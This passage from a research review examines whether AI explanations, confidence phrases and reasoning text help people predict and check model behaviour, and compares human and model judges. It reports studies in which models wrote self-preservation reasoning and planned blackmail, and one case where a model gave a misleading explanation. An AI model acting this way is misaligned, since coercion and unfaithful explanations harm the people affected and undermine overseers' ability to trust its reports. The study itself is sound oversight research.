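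Even in the study by Mayne and colleagues, the normalized gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation. It had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations left all five judges with the wrong prediction.

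Some prediction failures have causes other than a poor explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that asking for an explanation can affect its performance. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of the variation between runs by running two models repeatedly. A judge who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The real judges reached about 35% for both, so randomness explains only a small part of their errors.

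### Good predictions from a false account

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers by revealing what the model treats as true, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Could a llama outrun a bicycle?" and explains that llamas reach only 15 kilometres an hour. A judge can use that speed to predict its answers to many other questions about llamas. Those predictions may all be right even if the speed played no part in the first answer and the model said "no" only because questions of this form usually have that answer.

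The test can also fail a model whose answers are consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by stating that omnivores can use chopsticks. A judge who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict that the model answers "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" If the model does not treat pigs as omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The prediction is then wrong only because the judge and the model disagree about whether pigs are omnivores.

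An explanation may also help by doing part of the task for the judge. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations of answers about short passages, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. In one example, the judge without an explanation predicted that a model would give a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The explanation supplied a fact about the passage rather than about the model, which was that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. With that explanation, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

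Such facts should also help predict other models' answers, and they did. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama 3's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting those of two other models.

Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across five model families, the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to models' privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference shows that a model's own explanation contains something specific to that model, but this could be a belief about the world, like the llama's speed, rather than knowledge of its own reasoning.

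Third, the explanation may name something that merely tends to accompany the real cause. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. A researcher asks judges to predict the model's decisions on 100 altered applications. Both income and postcode improve in 80 of them, only income in ten, and only postcode in ten. A judge who believes the explanation predicts approval when income improves and refusal when it doesn't. The judge scores 80% overall, despite being wrong in all 20 cases where only one factor improves. Natural-looking inputs, in which the two usually change together, may therefore fail to expose a false explanation.

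### When "likely" means 55%

Readers also use a model's wording to judge whether an answer is correct. In experiments, judges read an answer containing a phrase such as "I am fairly sure" and estimate the chance that the answer is right. Researchers can compare this estimate with the model's internal probability and with how often such answers are correct.

Suppose a model calls 200 of its answers "likely" and readers take this to mean a 75% chance of being correct. They will expect 50 errors. If only 55% of these answers are correct, there will be 90 errors. A reader who accepts any answer they think has at least a 70% chance of being correct will accept all 200 and make nearly twice as many mistakes as expected.

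The model's internal probability helps show whether the wording or the estimate is at fault. If it averages 55% for these answers, the model's estimate is right but "likely" expresses it poorly, and a more cautious phrase would solve the problem. If it averages 75%, readers have understood the phrase as well as they could, but the estimate is too high. Matching the words more closely to that estimate would not help.

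Researchers often summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. The next table adds two more phrases to the example, again with invented numbers.

| Phrase | Answers | Readers' estimate | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 300 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| "Likely" | 200 | 75% | 55% | 20 |
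| "I am not sure" | 100 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The error is (300 × 5 + 200 × 20 + 100 × 0) / 600, or about 9 points.

A low calibration error does not guarantee useful estimates. In this example 420 of the 600 answers are correct, so a reader who assigned 70% to every answer would have an error of zero but could not tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

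### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge a model's answers. Each participant read answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

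For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter of its chosen answer, relative to the other letters. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants did not see these numbers.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models had written without any instruction about confidence. The table compares how well the models' probabilities and people's estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones.

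| Model | AUC of the model's probability | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers thus got little of the useful information in the models' probabilities. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than those probabilities, mostly because they overestimated how accurate the answers were. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their calibration error and everyone else's were both about 29 points.

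The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much people overestimate the models. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover all levels of model confidence about equally, so participants saw many on which the model was unsure. The models answered 50% to 63% of these questions correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overestimated the model here even if they interpreted its wording sensibly. These models are also several generations old, and the same level of trust may be more accurate for newer ones. But higher accuracy alone would not help readers identify the wrong answers.

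### Longer explanations and more confident readers

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording of the models' confidence and the length of their explanations. The researchers instructed each model to mention that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to write a long explanation, a short one, or none beyond the statement of confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34.

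With all three models, people's estimates were lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure". Readers therefore rank such phrases in the expected order, even if their estimates are inaccurate.

People also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with only a statement of confidence least. The extra text did not help them recognize errors, since the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. They suggest that training may contribute to the problem, because people who rate models' answers tend to prefer longer ones.

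The phrases in this experiment came from the instructions, not from the models' probabilities. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The instruction alone could have produced that statement, although a reader would take it as a sign of real doubt.

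Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases did match the models' probabilities. They kept only the judgements where the model had written "not sure" when its confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium, and "sure" when it was high. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. Because the researchers selected these judgements afterwards, no participants used a model whose words always matched its probabilities. People who did use such a model might learn to rely more on its wording.

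A model's stated confidence may also indicate how much to trust its explanation. In initial experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to improve predictions more when the model stated higher confidence in its answer.

In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, phrases that matched the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. Participants chose an answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The wording could show them that an answer was doubtful, but most did not know enough about the subject to find a better one.

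## What readers infer from a model's reasoning text

Reasoning text comes before the answer and helps produce it, so readers easily take it for a record of how the model got there. They infer that each step leads to the next, and that they can learn what the answer depended on by following the text.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue against this reading. They compare the model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each reset. The words have to help this person continue, but they need not include every calculation and may be in a private code that an onlooker would misread. Earlier the same year, three of the four researchers had tested how well people could identify which earlier step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one.

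### Deleting one step

The criterion in this experiment is deletion. A step depends on an earlier one if the model writes something different in its place once the earlier one is gone. The researchers built the questions as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two models that write reasoning text, solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Another model split the text into steps of one sentence each.
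2. The researchers chose a target step, deleted one earlier step, left the others in place and had the model write the target step again.
3. A language model rated how similar the old and new versions were in meaning and purpose, from 1 to 10. If they differed enough, the deleted step counted as influential.
4. Each question offered four earlier steps, one influential and three not. The judge had to pick the influential one.

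The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the deletion could change what they wrote. As a hint, judges also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when the influential step was missing.

Of the 84 people who took the test, 80 passed the attention checks. Each answered 50 questions, and their average accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 25% for chance. The best judge scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others (28% against 30%), and neither did those who already knew about reasoning text. Judges spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer did not improve their accuracy.

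Readers answered correctly 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% of the time for Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen result is below chance, so something in its text led them towards wrong options.

These averages are less precise than the 4,000 answers suggest, because they rest on only 50 questions, which correspond to the recordings in a playback experiment. Suppose accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average for questions of this kind could then lie between about 22% and 36%, however many people answered these 50. The 17-point gap between the two models would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. The experiment gives good evidence that people do badly on such questions, but weaker evidence that they do better than guessing or that DeepSeek's text is much easier to follow.

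### When most judges agreed

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the judges chose the same step. If they had been guessing, about a quarter would have chosen each option, so they clearly shared an interpretation of the text. That shared answer was correct on 10 of the 25 questions, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, which no whole number of questions out of 25 can produce, though 10 out of 24 would.)

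The most common answer was right on 10 of 25 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. Guessing would produce ten or more correct answers about 7% of the time. When the researchers loosened the rule to require only 30% agreement, the most common answer was again right 40% of the time. If that rule covered all 50 questions, the interval is 28% to 54%, which excludes chance. The most common answer is therefore probably somewhat more accurate than a guess, but how much more is uncertain.

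The other 15 questions are stronger evidence against relying on agreement among judges. On each of them, at least half of the judges chose the same wrong step, and recruiting more people who make the same mistake would only have increased agreement on that step.

### Which steps counted as correct

The published examples show what misled people. The table lists four questions on which most judges agreed and were wrong.

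| Problem | Target step | Most common choice | Correct choice | What the model wrote without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A download that restarts | Asks whether restarting loses all progress | The download has to restart from the beginning | "First, let me break down the problem into parts" | "Let me break it down step by step" |
| Discounted glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see" | "Therefore, the total cost should be" |
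| Sheep in three cities | Multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep" | A remark about working out Charleston's number first |
| A renovated house | A 100% increase is doubling | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value" |

In the first problem, the target step is a question about the restart, and the judges chose the line that mentions the restart. The correct choice was a filler line with no information about the download. The same thing happened in the question about discounted glasses, where the correct choice was "Okay, let's see". The judges were looking for the step that supplies the target's content, but the correct choice was the step whose absence changes the next sentence.

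### What deletion can get wrong

The judges' low score counts against them only as far as the answer key is sound, and these examples raise several doubts about it.

When the researchers deleted the filler line about the download, the model wrote another version of it. The target step changed only because the model added this sentence before going on, and the question about lost progress might have come next. A step can therefore count as influential because the model puts it back after it is deleted.

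A change of wording can also count as a change of content. In a problem about a dance class, the target step finds a quarter of 16 by dividing 16 by 4. After the deletion, the model instead began to multiply 16 by 0.25. Both give 4, and a reader interested in the argument would call them the same step.

Deletion can also miss a step that the model uses, if the same information appears elsewhere. For example, the fact in the line about Charleston's sheep also appears in the question and in another step just before the target. Deleting one of the three copies changes nothing, but the model may still depend on the fact. The judges who chose that line correctly identified the fact behind the multiplication by 4, and their only mistake was to treat that particular sentence as indispensable.

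Always taking the most probable token causes another problem. In the glasses problem, suppose the model gives "Wait" a 51% probability of being the next word and "Therefore" 49%. If deleting "Okay, let's see" shifts these to 49% and 51%, the whole sentence changes, and the criterion counts this as a dependence like any other. No reader could predict this change from the meaning of the text.

Finally, a text with a sentence removed is an artificial input for the model, because later sentences may refer to what was removed.

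These flaws in the answer key can explain only a small part of the judges' failure. If 40% of the questions had essentially arbitrary answers, a perfect reader would get the other 60% right and a quarter of the arbitrary ones, scoring 70%, or 45 points above chance. The judges' 4 points above chance would then be 9% of the achievable gain, compared with 5% if every answer were sound.

How the questions were selected matters more for how widely the result applies. The researchers made A, B, C and D correct equally often and listed the options in the order they appear in the text, so someone who always picked the step nearest the target would score 25%. In five of the eight published questions with high agreement, readers most often chose that nearest step. If steps in ordinary reasoning text mostly depend on recent ones, picking the nearest step works better there than it did in the test.

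*ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides some evidence that the dependencies one can read between sentences in reasoning text match how those sentences affect each other inside the model. These dependencies correlate positively with scores for how strongly one sentence affects another, but mainly because both tend to link sentences that are close together.

### Resampling instead of deleting

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a criterion that avoids several of these problems. They let the model write the rest of its text 100 times with a given sentence in place, and 100 times from the point just before it. In the second set, they keep only the texts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. The influence of the sentence on a later one is then:

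influence = P(later sentence appears, given the original sentence) − P(later sentence appears, given a different sentence)

If the later sentence appears in 80% of the first set and 30% of the second, the influence is 0.5. The near-tie between "Wait" and "Therefore" would give only about 0.02. A reworded sentence counts as the same one if a second model rates the two as similar enough. The researchers can also compare the final answers in the two sets to see how much a sentence affects them.

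When researchers delete a step and leave the later ones in place, they remove only its direct effect on the target. Resampling lets everything after the step change, so it also captures effects that pass through later steps.

In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first bit is a zero. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal, and the probability of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Deleting sentence 13 but keeping the conversion that follows it might leave the later steps unchanged.

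Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 reasoning texts on ten difficult problems. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work influenced the answer most. Calculations, which make up about a third of the sentences, had less influence, presumably because an earlier plan had often made them inevitable.

Resampling can remove an idea at one point in a text, but the model may still write it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea does not reappear in the rest of the text. This gives a cleaner comparison, but it selects texts in which the model never returned to the idea, and these may be unusual in other ways.

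Different causal criteria are also only loosely related. Bogdan and colleagues' second method stops the model from attending to one sentence and records how the probabilities of later words change. Its scores correlated with the resampling scores at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Part of the difference is noise, and part arises because one method measures direct effects and the other measures total effects. Judges who matched one criterion perfectly would still do poorly on the other, so the question of which step influenced another has a single correct answer only if the researcher specifies the kind of influence.

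Even careful readers may misjudge how much a step matters, because two steps can read alike and have very different effects. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. In one step the model writes that it may have set up the problem wrongly, and in a later step that it may have a point's coordinates wrong. The first step did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, but the second, which led it to find a sign error, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. A reader who worked through the geometry might also have found the sign error, but the wording alone gives little reason to treat the two steps differently.

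Du and colleagues also found that steps with a large effect on the answer are rarer on easy problems, including those in GSM8K. A model that is nearly certain to solve a problem from the start will reach the same answer through many different sequences of steps. The deletion experiment used such problems, so much of what its judges had to predict was how the text would continue, not the final answer. Harder problems might give readers more evidence for their predictions, or might be harder to follow.

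### Whether the model uses what a step says

Readers might misinterpret what a step does in the model's computation, even if the step has a large causal effect. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds 10 to each number before writing it down, then subtracts 10 when reading it back. The program depends on the written numbers, such as 15 and 24, but they would mislead a reader who took them at face value. The example proves that such a code is possible, but not that language models use one.

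Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this on a task where the reasoning text has an obvious natural reading. The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names and write down each name on the way. The researchers replaced one of these names with another that they knew should lead to a specific new answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the final answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases.

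They then kept the text the same and used activation patching to change the model's internal activity at the position of the written name, inserting activity from a run in which the name was different. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activity at a random position. In this task, the model mostly used the names as a reader would expect.

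Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model depends on its stated steps. They may be right, but patching could also understate that dependence, because a patch replaces activity in only one layer, while an edited word affects everything the model computes from it. Even when they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the answer had to depend on, the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time.

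Macar and colleagues found that edits can instead understate how much a model's reasoning affects its decision. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other texts had little effect on the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. A sentence that does not fit the model's reasoning may have little influence on what follows, whereas in the task with invented names the model had to use whichever name was there.

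Models also differ in how closely their reasoning text matches the steps they use. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching changed the answer as predicted in 68% of cases when the chain had two facts, but in only 30% when it had six. The researchers required the same format throughout and used only correct runs, so a reader would have had no obvious way to tell from the text which steps the model was relying on.

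### Noticing a plan

People don't read reasoning text only to work out which sentence led to which. A supervisor may only want to know whether a model has written that it intends to do something harmful. The deletion experiment did not test whether readers can tell this. Someone who cannot tell which sentence prompted "let me convert this to decimal" may still see that the model is about to convert a number.

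The resampling results suggest that noticing plans is worthwhile, because sentences that state a plan tend to have a large effect on what follows. They also suggest caution about stated motives. In the blackmail scenario, four models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the reason for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues found that such sentences were the easiest kind to remove by resampling, and that removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that planned the threatening email had more effect, so a reader trying to identify what influenced the outcome would probably do better to report the plan than the motive. The models may still have had a tendency towards self-preservation, but writing it down made little difference.

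Readers can also do well at checking whether the argument in the text is sound. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with an error planted in some versions. Participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer and a step that provided important support. The researchers measured agreement on these choices with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees.

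| Format | Agreement on the key step | Agreement on the supporting step | Planted error located | False alarms on correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 0.30 | 0.07 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority of several attempts | 0.37 | 0.19 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 0.26 | 0.30 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of subproblems | 0.19 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
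| General template, then solution | 0.11 | 0.09 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

With plain step-by-step text, people nearly always found the planted error, but they hardly agreed on which step gave important support. These results are compatible because a reader can spot a wrong multiplication without knowing what the model relied on. The comparison between formats is less reliable, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions for only two of the six formats.

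Lim and colleagues scored agreement instead of correctness because they considered the correct dependencies too hard to define. Their figures for key and supporting steps therefore describe only what readers took the text to mean. The figures also suggest that the wide agreement in the deletion experiment was partly due to its format, which offered four options and a hint, whereas Lim and colleagues let their participants choose among all the steps.

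Asking readers whether they understood gives even less information about the model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a yes-or-no question on whether the reasoning helped people understand how the model reached its answer. No response to this question can be marked wrong, and the same is true of asking whether a feature seems interpretable. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) links users' overestimation to how appealing they find reasoning text, not to how much they trust it. It suggests having people reason for themselves before they see the model's reasoning.

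A direct test of whether readers notice plans would need its own standard for judging their answers. The user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays reasoning text visually, asked people to summarize the model's main strategy and to name the step at which it became confident in its answer. Researchers could check responses to the second question by resampling to find the step after which the model nearly always reaches the same answer. For the first, they could stop the text after a stated plan, ask judges what the model will do next, and compare their predictions with many continuations generated from that point.

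## Replacing human judges with models

Researchers replace human judges with models mainly because people are expensive. The experiment in which people chose between photographs cost at least $12,000 and covered fewer than 800 features across nine image models. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) covers more than 70 million features and estimates that human judgements at that scale would cost over a billion dollars.

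A model can usefully replace human judges only if it ranks the items as people would. It should also do so for the same reasons, because a model that relies on an accidental cue will go wrong when the cue is missing. Researchers have to test both conditions on the kind of items they want judged, rather than assume they hold. In simulatability tests, for example, model judges gained far more from explanations than people did.

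### Finding the passage that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave people and language models the same test. It extends word intrusion from single words to passages. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model. One trial works as follows:

1. The researchers draw four excerpts, each 32 tokens long, that activate the feature about equally strongly.
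2. They add an intruder, an excerpt that activates other features but not this one.
3. They highlight the tokens on which the feature is active. In the intruder, they highlight about the same number of tokens at random.
4. The judge picks the intruder from the five excerpts, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly.

Researchers more often have one model describe a feature and another predict activations from the description. A low score may then mean only that the description was poor. The intruder test needs no description, and Paulo and Belrose argue that people can understand a feature intuitively even if they cannot describe it briefly.

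The two researchers were also the human judges. Their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, or 56% after correction for guessing, and reached 78% on excerpts with the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

The table shows how closely automatic scores tracked human scores for the same features. Of the other methods in the last three rows, one uses a small model to measure how similar activating excerpts are to each other, and two use written descriptions.

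| Automatic score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder test, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Similarity of excerpts | 0.48 |
| Predicting from a description whether a highlighted token activates the feature | 0.69 |
| Predicting from a description whether an excerpt activates the feature | 0.50 |

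Noise in the human scores probably explains part of the gap between 0.84 and 1, since people saw only 10 to 20 trials per feature. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, then with 15 trials each, even a model that matched the true scores exactly would correlate with the measured human scores at only about 0.92. Two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features, but each feature had only three to five trials, so one lucky guess changes a score by 20 points or more.

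Claude mostly scored lower than the human judges, so it underestimated how interpretable the features were. Paulo and Belrose welcome this as a sign that models are not finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. This is weak evidence, because a model could rely on such patterns for some features and still score lower on average. If a researcher used Claude's scores and called every feature scoring below 40% uninterpretable, they would exclude some that people understand.

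It is also unclear how other people would have done. Paulo and Belrose designed the test and knew that the highlights in the intruder were random. People new to the test might have scored closer to Claude, or found different features difficult.

Agreement between models cannot replace comparison with people. Scores from Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at only 0.77 and 0.78 with the human scores. Part of the gap arises because each model judged 100 trials per feature, which makes its scores less noisy. But the models may also share mistakes.

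Paulo and Belrose then gave Llama 3.1 70B a task they had not tested on people. All five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder did so more strongly or more weakly than the rest. The model found the weakest excerpt among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found strong excerpts among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below chance. Perhaps the strong excerpt looked like the clearest example of the theme, so one of the weak ones seemed out of place. The correlation with human scores doesn't show whether people would make the same mistake, because it comes from a different task.

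### Cues in the highlighting

If the random highlights in the intruder fall in unusual places, a judge can identify the intruder without knowing anything about the feature. Comparing a model with people does not rule this out, because both get the same highlights, and a cue that helps both can raise the correlation between them.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this problem in an intruder test for a model that predicts protein structure. The test used stretches of 33 amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The researchers centred each genuine stretch on the point where the feature was most active. If the intruder's marks were placed at random, its central amino acid would usually be unmarked, and a rule based only on the marks' positions would find the intruder 80.4% of the time.

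To remove this cue, Jedryszek and Crook copied the pattern of marks from another stretch that activates the feature onto the intruder. The position-only rule then scored 20.4% over 5,640 trials, where chance was 20.0%.

A smaller cue remained because the intruder, the borrowed pattern, could have more or fewer marks than the genuine ones. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 48% of the time when the intruder's number of marks stood out and 32% of the time otherwise. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that this cue accounted for about 3 percentage points of the judge's 34.3% overall accuracy.

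They also tested what else Claude might be using to pick the intruder. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids the marks covered was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude. Of the 17 features that Claude judged correctly in at least half the trials, the rule also reached that threshold on 16. In the 150 trials where the intruder and the genuine stretches had the same most common marked amino acid, Claude was right 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

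Responding to one amino acid is a real property of a feature. But a researcher looking for features that track a protein's function could easily misread a high score, because the test gives little evidence that Claude recognized anything beyond the amino acid. The instructions to start from the amino acids probably made Claude rely on them more. The study had no human judges, so it is unknown whether biochemists would have relied on them too.

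A technical setting can also make a capable judge score poorly. Jedryszek and Crook tested Claude on control features that each respond to a known amino acid. It scored 17% when they limited its answers to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512.

### When almost every answer matches

The case for replacing human judges with a model also depends on how researchers measure the model's agreement with people. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge features of sparse autoencoders and compared it with three people. Each person studied texts that activate a feature, described the feature in a sentence, and then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. With 30 features, each person made 450 yes-or-no predictions.

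On average, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as a person for 97.3% of the texts. But when Jin and colleagues compared the features' scores from people with their scores from the model, the average correlation was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

Raw agreement between a model and a human judge can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, just as it can between two people. If only 20 of the 450 texts activated their features, a program that always answered "no" would agree with a flawless human judge on 95.6% of the texts.

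The same thing happens when nearly all predictions are correct. Suppose a person makes six mistakes, each on a different feature, and the model makes six mistakes on six other features. They disagree on 12 of 450 texts, so they match on 97.3%, as in the study. Yet the correlation between their scores across features is −0.25, because the model makes no mistakes on the features where the person does.

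The real correlation of 0.74 shows that GPT-5-mini and the annotators tended to find the same features difficult. This is the more useful figure for working out which features people would understand.

Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge to compare five kinds of autoencoder, four of which had average scores between 0.912 and 0.924. GPT-5-mini and the annotators disagreed on 2.7% of texts, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest of those four scores. Random disagreements would largely cancel out over many features, but a slight bias towards one autoencoder's features could create or hide a gap that small.

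### Judging features by image similarity

For image models, a program that measures how alike two images look can replace human judges. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had such a program choose between two photographs, as people had done in the study of nine models. Its choices matched people's fairly well for the earlier layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well for later ones.

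Klindt and colleagues therefore concentrated on an early layer. However, they used a network with the same design as the original but trained on different photographs, and they applied their similarity measure to combinations of neurons as well as single ones. The human data covered only single neurons in the original network, so the comparison with people did not include the items on which they based their main conclusion.

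Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed a better score, which they first presented in a workshop paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers tuned to match human judgements of which images look alike. For each of the two query photographs, the program calculates:

*s* = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating references

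It then converts the difference between the two values into a probability of choosing correctly:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*s* of the strongly activating query − *s* of the weakly activating query)))

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. The constant α determines how quickly the probability rises as the difference between them grows. The researchers tuned α on 5% of the features that people had judged. A feature's final score is the average probability over 20 trials.

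The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across individual features and 0.98 across models. The result for individual features is close to the maximum of 0.82 that Zimmermann and colleagues estimate is possible, given the noise in judgements from about 30 people per feature.

They also tested the score on features that people had not yet judged. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 features with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring features and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen features in between. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with old data, though picking the extremes makes the groups easier to tell apart.

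The score predicts how well people do on this particular task. Its formula includes similarity to the weakly activating references, so it rewards choosing by elimination, as the human test does. The score therefore has the same flaw, however closely it matches human accuracy. Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its features respond to colour.

Zimmermann and colleagues were able to compare 835 models using the automatic score. More accurate image classifiers tended to have less interpretable features, with a correlation of −0.54. The study with human judges had found no such relationship, but it covered only nine models, which were too few to reveal a moderate one. The new result depends on the score working equally well for hundreds of models whose features people have never judged.

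Zimmermann and colleagues also hope that developers will eventually train models to score well. That training could produce features whose images DreamSim rates as similar but people do not, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with human judges.

### Asking a model what words ordinarily mean

Some American judges have consulted language models about ordinary meaning without first testing them against ordinary readers. In a 2024 insurance case, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". ChatGPT said it does, and so did Google's Bard. In a later case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently defined the phrase as requiring some tangible force.

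Supporters argue that models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, so their answers should reflect how people use words. Asking a model is also much cheaper than running a survey. And a court can publish the exact questions it asked and the answers the model gave, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein raise two objections in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the first being that models' answers are unstable. Changing the model, the settings or a small part of the question can change the answer, sometimes enough to change who wins the case. They compare asking a model to surveying one person, with an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. A court could get repeatable answers by fixing one model and one wording, but each arbitrary choice makes it harder to claim that the result is the ordinary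 meaning.

Their second objection is that even perfectly stable answers from a model may not measure what people understand. In the same way, a large and careful survey could show what people believe about the temperature of the sun, but it would not measure the temperature itself.

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who support the use of models, asked a model whether a clause in a prenuptial agreement referred to a couple's first divorce petition or a later one. The model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" a probability of 0.68%. These probabilities describe how the model would continue a text, not how many people would read the clause each way. A survey might find readers almost evenly divided.

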